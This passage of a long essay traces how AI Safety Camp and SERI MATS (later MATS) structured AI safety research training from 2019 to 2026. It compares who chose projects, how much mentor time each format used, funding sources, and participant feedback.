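The program, which began in October 2019, selected participants first, then developed topics, and then formed teams. All 44 applicants had to write a research proposal so the organizers could see whether they could frame a question. The organizers accepted 20, a smaller share than at any of the first five camps. For two weeks the participants commented on and expanded each other's ideas online. They then spent five days on a farm near Oxford discussing the ideas in more detail with ten senior researchers, some of whom stayed for the whole workshop and others for part of it. At the end of the workshop, the participants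 formed six teams, each with a specific project.

The teams spent another two weeks finishing their proposals and commenting on each other's. The remote work and the final retreat came after that. According to the AI Safety Research Program, each team left the retreat with a draft technical report and a plan for further work, and had three more weeks to finalize the draft.

This was closer to the 2018 proposal than AISC1 had been, because experts saw the ideas while participants could still drop them. It also dealt with the problem of finding advisers, since the organizers didn't have to guess which specialist each team would need. Ten researchers together could cover a fair range of topics, and they had already set the time aside. But the organizers had to bring them to a farm for several days, and the grant alone came to about $2,050 per participant, more than twice AISC3's cost per participant.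 The longer schedule and stricter selection make it hard to tell how much the workshop itself improved the projects.

### The camps go online

In 2020 the camps returned to a ten-day format, this time for North America. *Apply for AI Safety Camp Toronto 2020* invited early-career AI researchers and people who hoped to switch from other fields, and promised them "real, publishable research". The pandemic forced the camp online that May. The organizers had raised about $40,000, mostly for room and board that were no longer needed, and spent $11,162. The rest was enough to pay for all of AISC5.

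AISC5 was online from the start and lasted four months. Participants discussed possible projects, settled on a proposal, prepared as a team and then worked together in intensive sprints. They presented their results at a final weekend. As in the ten-day camps, participants chose their own questions, but they had more time to work on them.

Organizers of the later camps gave teams a list of mentors who were willing to help. Each team chose its topic first and then checked whether anyone on the list suited it. Asking mentors in advance solved the problem of slow replies, but the mentors didn't always suit the topics, and the organizers matched at most a few teams per camp with a suitable one.

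At AISC5, two of the six teams named a research mentor, and each was extending its mentor's work. One team adapted a design by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter for an agent that is pessimistic about unfamiliar situations and asks for help in them. The original required too much computation to run except in very simple environments, so the team looked for a version that needed less. The other team worked on how a system should balance conflicting objectives, and compared its methods with one from Peter Vamplew and his colleagues. Two teams are too few to establish a pattern, but participants may have found a mentor most easily when they chose a question close to that person's papers, and teams with more unusual ideas probably had to work without one.

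Of the two problems Linsefors had described in 2018, the organizers made more progress on team formation, whose average rating rose from 3.39 out of 5 at AISC1 to 4.22 at AISC5. The average rating for mentors and feedback, which they first asked about at AISC4, fell from 3.72 to 3.58 a year later. For AISC6 they reversed the order, so that mentors picked the topics and participants applied to work on them.

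## SERI MATS in 2021 and 2022: one stream per mentor

In autumn 2021, Oliver Zhang and Victor Warlop, who had worked on hackathons and summer research programs for SERI, recruited Evan Hubinger as the mentor for SERI MATS, then looked for trainees who could work on his research problems.

### The trial under Hubinger

Zhang and Warlop found their first participants by asking discussion leaders of AGI Safety Fundamentals, the online reading course, which of their participants seemed promising, and then interviewing the people they named. They paid those they accepted to work ten hours a week for six weeks. Participants worked through a reading list by Hubinger, and then each wrote a distillation, a clearer and expanded account of an existing piece of research, usually an AI Alignment Forum post. Each participant chose a text that interested them from those Hubinger had picked.

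Attendees at MIRI's writing days had to come up with their own ideas to write about. In the trial, Hubinger supplied the idea, and participants had to show that they understood it and could take it a little further. This was a sensible test for people about to spend two months on Hubinger's problems, though it did little to measure whether they could find good problems themselves.

The organizers planned to publish 10 to 15 of these posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum between December 7 and 17, 2021. They invited readers to vote and comment, but Hubinger decided who continued. Other researchers he knew could also ask to mentor a participant whose post they liked.

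Those who continued spent two months on a problem from Hubinger's list, alone or in teams. The organizers hoped to repeat the program if he judged the research good. Trainees could choose among his texts and later among his problems, but he had drawn up both lists. The organizers also limited the work to "alignment theory", by which they meant reasoning about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments.

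Accounts differ on how many people reached the research stage. Hubinger's account to Leong implies about seven, but Ryan Kidd, a physicist from Australia who was one of them, told Jacob Haimes, host of the podcast *Into AI Safety*, that there were five. A couple of people may have qualified but not finished.

Kidd remembers the pilot as fairly informal. He came to Berkeley while it was running and gave the organizers several suggestions, and they invited him to help run the next round. Zhang later left to start the Center for AI Safety with the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, and Warlop left after him. Kidd has run MATS with Christian Smith since then, so one of Hubinger's first trainees had a large part in designing the later formats.

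### A scholar's route through summer 2022

Kidd was in charge of choosing mentors for the second round, and he told Haimes that reading Hubinger and Paul Christiano during the trial had influenced him greatly. The April 2022 announcement named six mentors: Hubinger, Alex Gray, Beth Barnes, John Wentworth, Leo Gao and Stuart Armstrong. The Long-Term Future Fund's grant report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also lists Mark Xu, who presumably joined after applications opened.

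Someone who wanted to work with Wentworth, for example, began by answering his selection questions in writing. The organizers had asked each mentor for questions that would be enough to identify people the mentor would be happy to supervise. Applicants who also wanted to work with Barnes had to answer her questions too. The organizers extended the deadline from May 15 to May 22 but still hoped to announce results by May 27, which left only five days to read the last applications. One applicant had heard nothing by the end of May 27 and received an acceptance soon afterward.

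According to the schedule in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the scholar then spent about ten hours a week from June 6 to July 1 reading about a research agenda and discussing it online with the rest of the cohort. From July 4 to 15, the scholar and mentor worked together on a "research sprint" to find out whether they suited each other. The program seems to have kept the trial's practice of writing distillations in some form, because on July 18 a participant posted a distillation of Hubinger's work and labeled it as written for SERI MATS.

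If the sprint went well, the scholar moved to Berkeley for eight weeks of research, from July 25 to September 16. The organizers arranged events with local alignment researchers. They paid the stipend in two parts: $6,000 for completing the reading and the sprint, and $16,000 at the end. They were willing to keep funding promising scholars afterward, at the mentors' discretion. In its later summary of the cohort, MATS lists the online part as five weeks, not six, so the organizers may have shortened it.

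Under this schedule, applicants made their most important research decision in May, when they chose whose questions to work on, before they had done the reading or worked with the mentor. The sprint gave them a chance to reconsider, but by then they had spent four weeks preparing for one agenda, and leaving would have meant missing the main part of the program. Participants in the first AI Safety Camp also settled their topics early, but no one outside the team could stop them from changing course later.

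### Seventeen mentors and separate streams

The program grew from one mentor to seventeen in under a year. The trial began around the end of October 2021 with Hubinger as the only mentor. Six mentors were available by April 2022, and seventeen were listed when applications for the winter cohort opened on September 24. Four of the six from April were still on the list: Barnes, Hubinger, Wentworth and Armstrong.

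Teams at the first AI Safety Camp had sent their proposals to Armstrong, Victoria Krakovna and Owain Evans. All three were now MATS mentors, and trainees applied to join their research.

In the trial, applicants could work only with Hubinger, on his view of the problem. By winter there were seventeen mentors, and applicants could choose between different kinds of research. For instance, Vanessa Kosoy works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, while Neel Nanda studies what happens inside trained neural networks. The organizers kept "Theory" in the program's name, although the program by then included more than reasoning from first principles.

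Kidd, Warlop and Smith (2022), in *SERI MATS Program*, called the groups "streams" and gave each one its own research agenda and selection questions. Applicants sent a résumé and answers for each stream they wanted to join, and the organizers assessed each application separately. They warned that some questions were hard and that one strong application might be worth more than several moderate ones, which gave applicants a reason to commit to one agenda early. Separate assessment also meant that a popular mentor could turn away good people while another mentor had nobody suitable. In summer 2023, one mentor took no scholars because no applications met their standards.

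The organizers lengthened the online training to six weeks, at 10 to 20 hours a week, and scheduled it for November and December. Selected scholars then spent eight weeks in Berkeley, from January 3 to February 24, 2023, working 40 hours a week. They could then extend their stay in the program by two months, in Berkeley or London, pending their mentor's review.

In Berkeley, scholars could expect to meet their mentor for one to two hours a week and exchange messages in between. Those meetings took up at most a twentieth of a scholar's working time, so other people had to do much of the teaching. MATS staff worked as teaching assistants and sometimes helped with research supervision. Scholars also had seminars or workshops two or three times a week, often with outside researchers. The organizers also planned an advanced alignment curriculum, reading lists for particular mentors, and workshops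 on rationality.

That winter MATS also introduced Scholar Support, a group of staff who met scholars one-on-one to help them plan their research and get past obstacles. According to *How MATS addresses mass movement building concerns* (2023), one purpose was to help with problems that scholars would not take to their mentor. According to MATS's review of its summer 2023 program, mentors assessed scholars for the next stage and sometimes for outside funders, which gave scholars a reason to hide their difficulties. Scholar Support therefore did not share what it learned with the people assessing scholars. This problem came with the mentor-stream format. Participants in an AI Safety Camp risked less by admitting they were stuck, because their advisers had much less power over their future.

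### Room for scholars' own questions

The organizers intended scholars to move eventually from their mentor's questions to their own. In April 2022 they preferred that scholars work on mentors' agendas for "the first few months". The summer program, including the reading, lasted less than four months, so a scholar could have finished it without reaching a question of their own. By October the organizers expected the change to start sooner. Kidd and colleagues wrote that mentors would "initially" choose the research directions, but that by default scholars should develop an independent direction as the program went on.

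At one or two hours a week for eight weeks, a scholar had only 8 to 16 hours with the mentor to learn the agenda, report on the assigned work and argue for something different. An extension would give them longer but required the mentor's approval, so a scholar who wanted to leave the mentor's direction had a reason to stay on good terms with the mentor until the extension was settled.

Scholars could also apply for money elsewhere. In September and October 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund awarded at least four people from MATS between $40,000 and $100,000 each to continue their research for six months to a year. According to Bergal and colleagues, one of these grants supported Jeremy Gillen in continuing work he had started during the program. Mentors' opinions could matter here too. When a team of four applied in early 2023 to continue its MATS project, the grantmaker Thomas Larsen had reservations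 about their short research records. He wrote that strong references from Wentworth and from Colin Burns, whose paper the team was building on, made him much more excited about the project.

Applicants whose agenda matched none of the seventeen mentors' could submit their own research proposal. The organizers said this route would probably be more selective than applying to a mentor, but they were willing to take outstanding people. They didn't say who would supervise these scholars. The AI Safety Research Program, by contrast, had required a proposal from every applicant.

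Most scholars who had some say over their research question were given that say by their mentor. In MATS's survey of its summer 2023 scholars, about a quarter reported "total creative control" over their research direction. Another quarter picked a project from a list or were assigned one, and the rest were somewhere in between. These are scholars' own descriptions, and they come from the cohort after the winter one, but they suggest that "mentor-assigned" describes the application process better than what happened in every stream. Even scholars with complete control had entered their stream by answering a particular mentor's questions, and mentors presumably favored people who already found their agenda plausible.

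### Who paid for the program

Funding grew about as fast as the list of mentors. Open Philanthropy granted about eighteen times as much for the third cohort, in November 2022, as it had for the first a year earlier. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — SERI MATS Program* (2022) gives the date of one of the third-cohort grants. Open Philanthropy's *Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London* (2022) records a separate grant to Conjecture, an alignment company that helped the program operate in London.

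| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $195,000 | First cohort |
| February 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | Oliver Zhang | $3,600 | Running the program with Hubinger |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $1,008,127 | Second cohort |
| June 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | Victor Warlop | $316,000 | Second cohort |
| June 2022 | Long-Term Future Fund | Victor Warlop | $27,000 | Past work managing the first two rounds |
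| October 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Conjecture | $457,380 | London program |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | BERI | $2,047,268 | Third cohort |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Third cohort |

In January 2023, Open Philanthropy revised the figure for the second cohort, so it may include money added after the summer. The source of the winter stipends is also uncertain. The organizers told applicants that the Long-Term Future Fund had offered to pay for the stipends, but the fund's public list has no separate grant for them between July 2022 and March 2023. Some grantees asked the fund to leave them out of its public reports, and the June grant may have covered part of the cost.

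Caleb Parikh, who wrote up the $316,000 grant for the fund, argued that junior researchers had very few ways to try alignment research before MATS. Many found a mentor through a cold email or a meeting at a conference. He was puzzled that more research organizations didn't run large internship programs, and guessed that MATS was better at it than an organization doing it for the first time, especially at providing housing and a community. He also thought a disadvantage of MATS was that scholars had fewer natural routes into a job with a manager than interns did.

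Open Philanthropy provided about 94 percent of the $5.6 million in the table. It also supplied about 45 percent of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, according to Bergal and colleagues. Kidd says MATS never took money from FTX, so it avoided the loss that AI Safety Camp suffered when FTX collapsed, but it depended heavily on one funder.

That dependence affected who chose the research questions, because scholars could only join agendas whose mentors MATS had agreed to support. Kidd told Haimes that from the beginning he had tried to work out how Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, made funding decisions, and to reproduce the process. He set up a committee of the experts the funder would have consulted and used their advice to select mentors. Haimes suggested that this meant choosing mentors according to where the money came from. Kidd rejected that description and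 said that for at least the past two and a half years MATS had picked mentors without consulting the funder. He agreed, though, that in the early days MATS and the funder had discussed at more length which kinds of research the funder wanted to support. The early cohorts' research questions therefore depended partly on the funder's views as well as the mentors'.

### Assigning projects in 2025 and 2026

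MATS, now an independent organization, still groups its trainees, whom it now calls fellows, into streams, but streams differ in how much they let a fellow decide. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, participants would develop their research directions with their mentors and become more independent over time. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks say they will assign the direction and let fellows decide how to pursue it. Some biosecurity mentors offer a short list of projects, and another lets the fellow propose one if the mentor agrees to it. In the Anthropic stream, mentors pitch projects at the start, and fellows can pitch their own. Fellows have about a week to try projects before they submit their preferences, and the mentor who pitched a project becomes its primary mentor. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes a cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, with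 about 2,200 applicants. Of the 108 applicants who accepted an offer, 40 joined the stream they had ranked first, according to MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching* (2026). For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS's *Frequently asked questions* lists a stipend of $1,600 a week for twelve weeks, with a possible extension of 6 or 12 months for fellows whose mentors endorse them. About three-quarters of fellows continue into the extension, where MATS expects them to work with a high degree of autonomy. The extension makes up about 60 percent of all fellows' time in the program, according to *Applying to MATS* (2026), so most fellows now have far longer than the eight weeks of 2022 to find their own research question.

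## Why organizers gave the choice of project to mentors

SERI MATS trainees never had the choice of project. AI Safety Camp changed who proposed projects more than once. Participants proposed them up to AISC5 in 2021, and established researchers did so for AISC6 in early 2022. That October, AISC7 brought invited researchers together in small groups. From AISC8 in 2023, projects came from research leads, who did not have to be senior. Established researchers therefore chose the projects at only one of the large camps. The two programs' organizers gave different reasons for their designs, although both were responding to the shortage of experts.

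### The SERI MATS argument

In April 2022, the SERI MATS organizers wrote in *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* that they designed the program to support many agendas and "decorrelate failure" because the field was pre-paradigmatic.

Suppose each agenda has a 90 percent chance of failing, independently of the others. With six agendas, one for each mentor listed that April, the chance that all of them fail is 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. With seventeen, the number of mentors that winter, it is about 17 percent. But this benefit depends heavily on independence. Agendas that rest on the same mistaken assumption about how AI will develop can fail together, and mentors who read and discuss each other's work probably share a few assumptions.

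Spreading the risk also doesn't justify choosing mentors' questions over trainees', because thirty trainees with thirty ideas would spread it more widely than six mentors with six, as long as some of the trainees' ideas were good. The organizers favored mentors' questions mostly because of their beliefs about training.

The SERI MATS organizers believed that working one-to-one with a mentor was the best and quickest way to learn to do alignment theory, and that a reading curriculum alone was worse for many people. That is plausible, but trainees at the early camps had learned by attempting a project in a team, sometimes with an expert's comments on the plan, and the organizers didn't say why one-to-one mentoring would be better than that.

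In *Theory of Change for AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors agreed that an experienced mentor speeds up learning but denied that anyone strictly needs one, since otherwise nobody could have started the field. She also thought that senior people in AI safety have less know-how to pass on than those in a mature field like physics, in which she has a doctorate. She wanted some junior people to try their own ideas, because the field needs exploration.

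The point about the field's founders is fairly weak, because people can manage without a mentor and still take years longer than necessary. The comparison with physics is a more serious problem for the SERI MATS argument. If researchers don't agree on the right methods, at least some mentors are probably teaching the wrong ones. But a mentor with the wrong agenda can still be good at spotting gaps in an argument, and a scholar can learn that skill while working on an idea that fails.

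The organizers called mentor time their limiting constraint and drew two conclusions from it. One was that they should filter applicants strictly, even if that meant rejecting some strong ones. A weak scholar takes up a quarter of the available time of a mentor who has four scholars. The mentor loses little when a strong applicant is turned away, provided another good one is available. Most of the loss falls on the rejected applicant and the field.

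Strict filtering fits awkwardly with another of their beliefs, that many people could become alignment researchers if they didn't face ordinary obstacles, such as not knowing a potential mentor, having no peers to discuss research with, not having enough money, or being unwilling to take the risk. The stipends, offices and shared housing helped with these problems once someone was in the program. But a person who has never had anyone to discuss alignment with will probably do worse on a mentor's selection questions than an equally able person who has.

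The other conclusion was that the program should be "mentor-centered". The organizers were willing to adapt its structure to what mentors wanted, and mentors could leave at any time. The organizers also hoped scholars would produce useful work for mentors as research assistants, which helps explain why they preferred scholars to begin with the mentor's agenda. A scholar who pursues an original idea may help the field a lot, but doesn't get any of the mentor's own work done. Assigning the question was also a way to teach scholars.

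The organizers wanted scholars to progress from assisting mentors to pursuing original agendas and mentoring others, which would eventually reduce the shortage. The AISC founders had a similar long-term aim, but the two groups disagreed about whether someone becomes an independent researcher faster by starting on their own question or on someone else's.

### Three redesigns of AI Safety Camp

Ellen, the camp's program coordinator, explained the AISC6 redesign in a comment under *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*. At the previous few camps, most teams had not found a suitable mentor after choosing a topic, so the organizers rearranged the format "to serve our mentors better". Each mentor picked an open problem, and participants applied to work on it.

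*Applications for AI Safety Camp 2022 Now Open!* lists John Wentworth, Beth Barnes, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Kokotajlo among the mentors. The first three were also on the SERI MATS list that summer. Participants would work one hour on a normal weekday and seven hours on weekend sprint days. Some projects needed no particular background, and a few called for an unusual one, such as evolutionary genetics or history.

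The organizers addressed the call to people who didn't yet feel they had enough "research taste" to choose their own problems. MSFP had tried to teach people to find good questions, whereas AISC6 let participants start research before they could do that. This opened the camp to people who might have struggled at AISC1.

Steiner guessed that the organizers had changed the format because some earlier participants chose poor projects and ran into trouble. He expected the topics to improve, but he wasn't sure that this would outweigh the effects on mentors' and teams' engagement. He hadn't spoken to the organizers, and Ellen's explanation was about mentors rather than bad topics. But the wording of the call somewhat supports Steiner's guess, and the organizers could easily have had both problems in mind.

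Mentors had less control over AISC6 than the format suggests. Ellen reported that at least half of the teams explored angles their mentors hadn't planned. A mentor who sets a problem and then sees the team only occasionally can do little to keep the team on it. The teams still began from their mentors' view of what mattered.

Ellen also tried to estimate how mentoring affected the research. He compared the mentors' involvement at AISC6 with quick comments on a team's proposal and later draft, which is roughly what the founders had planned in 2018. He guessed that the greater involvement was somewhat more likely than not to increase the total output of research within established paradigms, but that it made teams less likely to produce anything that would change the paradigm. He formed these impressions as an organizer while the camp was still running, and he said he was very unsure about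 the effect over decades. Still, the tradeoff is plausible, because a mentor who steers a team away from approaches that have already failed can also steer it away from a good idea that resembles one of them.

Refine, a small program that Adam Shimi started in London in 2022, tested whether people would develop new approaches if they had the time and freedom. It paid aspiring researchers for three months to find and develop their own ideas. Shimi, who had helped organize AISC6, looked for people who thought in unusual ways. According to Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*, two of the five participants in the first cohort went on to pursue their own research bets, but neither bet was radically different from established approaches. Five people are too few to show much, and new paradigms are rare in any field. Still, Refine is a reason to doubt that mentors were the main thing stopping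 trainees from inventing them. The loss Ellen expected could be real but small for any one cohort.

The organizers didn't regard mentor-proposed projects as the final format either. While AISC6 was running, they were planning for AISC7 to have about six past participants and reviewers, all with some experience of running research, each invite independent researchers to work on a neglected area. In the end there were three groups, and 11 researchers met near Prague for ten days. Ellen considered this format closer to a research lab than to the earlier camps. It gave the choice of project to people who had more experience than a typical trainee but didn't have to be among the field's best-known researchers.

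AISC8 applied a similar idea to a much larger online camp. The organizers invited people to propose projects, helped them develop their ideas into detailed plans, and published the plans so that anyone could read them and apply. According to *AI Safety Camp Virtual Edition 2023*, a research lead guided the project and chose a new direction if the plan failed, but did the same kind of research as the rest of the team. A separate coordinator could handle meetings and check on progress. Linsefors and Ellen each led a project themselves.

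The table shows how the camp changed between AISC5 and AISC8. The figures come from AI Safety Camp, whose count of 12 teams for AISC5 is probably too high.

| Edition | Who proposed projects | Applications | Interviews | Took part | Teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISC5, 2021 | Participants | 39 | 28 | 22 | 12 |
| AISC6, 2022 | Mentors | 229 | 81 | 45 | 13 |
| AISC7, 2022 | Experienced researchers | By invitation | – | 11 | 3 |
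| AISC8, 2023 | Research leads | 22 to lead, 219 to join | 118 for team places | 14 leads, 65 team members | 16 |

Linsefors said that research leads solved a practical problem with forming teams. At the first five camps, teams formed after a group brainstorm, which was hard to coordinate and sometimes produced teams whose members "only superficially wanted the same thing". For example, two people might sign up for a project on human values and discover a week later that one wants to run experiments and the other wants to do philosophy. A published plan lets applicants see which kind of work a project involves before they apply.

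Her description probably fits some of the early camps better than others. Linsefors organized AISC1 and then none until AISC8. The average rating for team formation rose a good deal between AISC1 and AISC5, the last camp where participants proposed the projects. The rating for topic generation at AISC5 was 4.06 out of 5, nearly as high as at AISC1 on Gran Canaria. These ratings could be too favorable, since participants who dropped out because they disliked their team might not have filled in the form. Even so, the organizers seem to have become better at forming teams by the time they abandoned this method. But AISC5 had only 22 participants, and group brainstorming might not have worked as well with the 65 team members at AISC8.

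The burden of selecting people is a better-documented reason. In *Funding case AI Safety Camp*, the organizers called team applications the most time-intensive part of running the camp. Reviewers often couldn't tell whether an applicant suited a project that required specialized knowledge, whereas research leads usually knew whom they wanted to work with. If AISC6's four organizers had shared its 81 interviews equally, each would have done about 20. AISC8 had 118 interviews, but research leads did them, which relieved the organizers of most of the work. The average across the 14 leads would have been about eight.

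The increase in applications can't explain why the camp first gave the choice to mentors, because it came after the organizers had already changed the format. AISC5 had received only 39 applications, and the large increase came with AISC6. The famous mentors on the list may have attracted some of the additional applicants, in which case the new format contributed to the problem that a later redesign solved.

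Research leads did not need much seniority. In one call for applicants, Linsefors and Ellen accepted anyone who had spent at least a year in a doctorate, completed a program such as AISC, Refine or SERI MATS, or gained comparable experience. Jeremy Gillen worked in a mentor's stream as a SERI MATS scholar in 2022. Less than a year later, in the spring of 2023, he led a project at AISC8 and set a question for others to work on.

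The organizers also avoided judging proposals by how well they fitted an established agenda. In the comments under *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Linsefors wrote that the solution to alignment might well be something nobody had thought of yet. She accepted projects if the plan was reasonable, the lead could explain how it might reduce the risk from AI, and the project wasn't too likely to do harm. SERI MATS also diversified, but across a list of experts rather than anyone who could make a sensible case.

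The new format gave most participants less freedom than the early camps had. They could choose among published projects but no longer helped to invent them. Linsefors acknowledged this loss but thought it was worth accepting. Some research leads ignored her warnings and let their teams help decide what to do. She said she would like to see more of this at future camps, but only under leads who met a higher standard, because such projects are harder to run than ones with a fixed plan.

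### How many hours an expert gives

SERI MATS and the first camp's founders both considered expert time scarce but drew opposite conclusions from that. Their plans give enough detail to roughly compare what each design required.

In *AI Safety Research Camp*, the founders asked an adviser for one or two sessions of several hours on the project plans and about the same on the draft papers. Teams were to have three to five members. The calculation below assumes one adviser per team and two to four sessions of three hours each, or 6 to 12 hours in total. For SERI MATS, it uses the winter 2022–23 program, for which SERI told applicants to expect one to two hours a week with their mentor over eight weeks.

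| | Low estimate | Middle | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISC adviser's hours per team | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Members per team | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| AISC adviser's hours per participant | 1.2 | 2.25 | 4 |
| SERI MATS mentor's hours per scholar | 8 | 12 | 16 |

On the middle estimates, a hundred hours of expert time would be enough for about 44 AISC participants or eight SERI MATS scholars, so each scholar used about five times as much. Different combinations of the low and high estimates give ratios from 2 to 13. The true ratio was probably near the upper end or above it, because the SERI MATS figure leaves out time spent on messages, on selecting applicants and before the Berkeley phase. Many of the experts AISC1 contacted were also slow to reply, so its teams may have received less advice than the founders planned.

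Because experts have limited time, the camp is the better choice if the goal is to give as many people as possible some contact with an expert. SERI MATS makes better use of that time only if each scholar benefits several times as much as a camp participant, or if scholars save their mentors some time in return.

The second possibility requires only a small saving. A scholar who worked 40 hours a week for eight weeks would put in 320 hours. If that work saved the mentor 16 hours, or 5 percent of the scholar's time, the mentor would break even on the longest schedule of meetings. But a beginner's work also takes time to explain and check, and some of it would be work the mentor never intended to do. The saving also mostly disappears when the scholar chooses a question unrelated to what the mentor wants done.

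Ellen thought that supervision at AISC6 did not increase the total amount of research over the camp's five months, compared with mentors and participants working on different topics. His participants worked part-time and had gone through a less demanding selection than SERI MATS scholars, so his experience may not carry over to a full-time program. Still, it suggests that mentors shouldn't count on supervision to produce more research right away.

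The founders of AISC had also doubted that experts would supervise a project from start to finish. But the SERI MATS mentors in 2022 included Krakovna, Armstrong and Evans, who had commented on AISC1 teams' proposals, according to Linsefors.

Mentors may have had more time by then, or more interest in training people. SERI MATS also offered them much more in return. A mentor could set the selection questions, choose the topic and leave at any time, and the program's staff did much of the teaching. The AISC founders had relied more on personal contacts. McGrath had arranged to work with Evans as an intern, and Krakovna had commented on the camp's proposal. Experts' willingness to help probably depended partly on what organizers offered, so the supply of expert time was less fixed than the founders had assumed.

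Both programs were careful with experts' time because it was scarce, but that scarcity did not determine who should choose the research question. The SERI MATS organizers asked experts for far more time than the camp's founders did, and letting mentors choose the topic made that request easier to accept.

### The pandemic, money, courses and new mentors

The pandemic was the most visible of several other changes between 2018 and 2022 that the organizers mentioned less often when they explained their formats. It moved the camp online in 2020, but participants still chose their own projects at AISC4 and AISC5, so moving online didn't by itself require mentors to choose. It may have made AISC6 easier to organize, since mentors could meet their teams without traveling, but the organizers didn't give that as a reason. The pandemic also poorly explains the design of SERI MATS, which invited its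 scholars to live and work in Berkeley.

Funding also increased. In *Long-Term Future Fund*, Bergal (2021) expected the fund to spend $3 million to $8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists $85,000 for AI Safety Camp to run one virtual and one in-person edition. By July 2022, the camp had also received $130,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder of work on AI risk, according to the EA Forum.

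This money made a paid, full-time program in Berkeley possible, but it is a much weaker explanation for mentor-proposed projects. Letting a mentor choose the question costs an organizer almost nothing extra, and AISC6 used mentor-proposed projects while spending only $3,013 on operations, or $67 per participant.

Funders may have influenced the formats through their preferences as well as the size of their grants. Ellen wrote that he had heard that another AI safety training organization, which he didn't name, had to choose research areas that Open Philanthropy's staff liked, and that he and Linsefors weren't prepared to do this. This is broadly consistent with Kidd's account of discussing research areas with the funder in the early days of MATS, though Kidd didn't describe this as a concession. A program that lists its mentors and their agendas in advance is easier for a funder to assess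 than one whose participants haven't yet chosen their topics. No organizer gave this as a reason for choosing the mentor format, so any effect on the design is a guess.

The evidence better supports another cause, the growth of reading courses. In December 2021, SERI said SERI MATS was meant to help people move from a reading group, such as AGI Safety Fundamentals, to working on alignment as a job. The courses had produced people who knew the main arguments but had little research experience. Mentors could start them on a research problem right away, which made each hour of mentoring more productive.

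But people who know the main arguments are also better prepared to choose their own question. The AISC1 participants already knew the field fairly well, which was one reason the camp could let them propose the projects. The courses are therefore a better explanation of why organizers could fill a research program with well-prepared applicants than of who set the questions.

The increase in potential mentors probably mattered more, since an organizer who wanted seventeen mentors in 2018 would have had fewer people to ask. SERI MATS grew from one mentor to seventeen partly by recruiting people who had been senior for years, such as Krakovna and Armstrong. Others were quite new to the role. Hubinger had attended MIRI's workshop for research interns in 2018, three years before he became the program's only mentor. Alexander Turner received $30,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2021 for his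 own research on how to stop AI systems from causing side effects, and he was on the SERI MATS mentor list by September 2022.

AI Safety Camp moved away from established mentors just as their number was growing. SERI MATS was now recruiting the same people, and it could offer them full-time scholars instead of volunteers who worked an hour a day. The camp's organizers later listed not having to compete for "scarce mentor time" as an advantage of using research leads. They didn't say they had lost any mentors to SERI MATS, but Wentworth, Barnes and Armstrong had all worked with both programs within a few months. A part-time camp with little money had a better chance of recruiting people who were not yet well known and wanted help with their own projects.

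## What participants and mentors said about each format

Trainees rated both programs highly but differed on how much their mentors mattered. Camp participants told Charlie Steiner that mentors had mattered little. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that 61 percent of scholars in that cohort said at least half the program's value had come from their mentor. The most likely reason for the difference is that MATS mentors spent more time with their trainees, rather than who chose the research question.

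### The first two camps

Linsefors reported that at least two AISC1 participants had changed their career plans toward AI safety, and that eight more felt more motivated or confident about doing research. Together they made up about half the camp. Many of the camp's participants had already decided on research careers.

A much fuller set of answers survives from AISC2. The camp's number isn't on the feedback form, but respondents mention traveling to Prague and compare the event with the first camp, and their average rating for topic generation matches the figure the organizers later gave for AISC2. Of the 27 participants the organizers counted, 21 filled in the form.

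Sixteen of the 21 respondents gave the camp the top overall rating, and the average was 4.76 out of 5. Their lowest ratings were for topic generation and for the preparation phase (3.33), when each team had to turn its topic into a project. One respondent wanted teams to state a research question before anyone joined, because many topics only named an interesting area. Another ended up on a team of people whose preferences didn't match anyone else's, and found it hard to work together without a common subject. A third thought they would have felt more responsible for the project if they had been more involved in forming the team.

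Experiences with advisers also varied. One team received surprisingly detailed comments from three advisers. A member of another team had hoped for more support from senior researchers, having been led to expect it at the interview. Someone else liked that the organizers left them alone.

People could therefore love the camp while thinking it handled the choice of research question badly. Their overall ratings are good evidence that they enjoyed ten days of research with others who shared their interests, but weak evidence that they worked on the right questions.

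### Steiner's interviews

Steiner, an independent alignment researcher, interviewed a sample of camp participants and mentors in early 2022, but didn't say how many or how he chose them. None were from AISC6, the first camp with mentor-proposed projects. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, he listed six things a camp might do for people or for the field, and estimated how much some of them contributed to the camp's value.

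Before the interviews, he attributed an estimated 35 percent of the benefits to signalling (helping skilled people show future employers and collaborators what they can do), 25 percent to the research itself and 15 percent to learning. Afterward, he attributed 35 percent to testing fit (finding out whether one wants to do alignment research), 30 percent to signalling and 15 percent to research. Other benefits made up the rest.

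These weights are one person's impressions, not a count of answers. Ellen said they matched his view of the first five camps, though he thought connections with other researchers had also mattered a lot for some careers. Someone who helped organize AISC1 and AISC8 later found Steiner's description reassuringly familiar.

Steiner's interviewees had picked projects that excited them, but they had only about a hundred hours and mostly wanted to produce something they were proud of. They often valued what they learned about themselves. Several left with a new idea only loosely related to their project, and some decided that alignment research wasn't for them, which Steiner counted as a success. He noted that the camp attracted people who were already becoming more involved in the field, so it was hard to tell how much of their later enthusiasm came from the camp.

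One person was surprised by how little value mentorship had. He said that unless a mentor "really put in the hours", which most understandably did not, participants made the project decisions themselves, and the mentor offered occasional advice and proofread the final report.

If testing fit is the main benefit, letting participants choose their own question helps even when the question is poor. Someone who picks a question and gets stuck learns something about independent research that someone who is given a problem may not. Steiner also thought that closer supervision might make a good project a weaker signal of ability, particularly in conceptual work.

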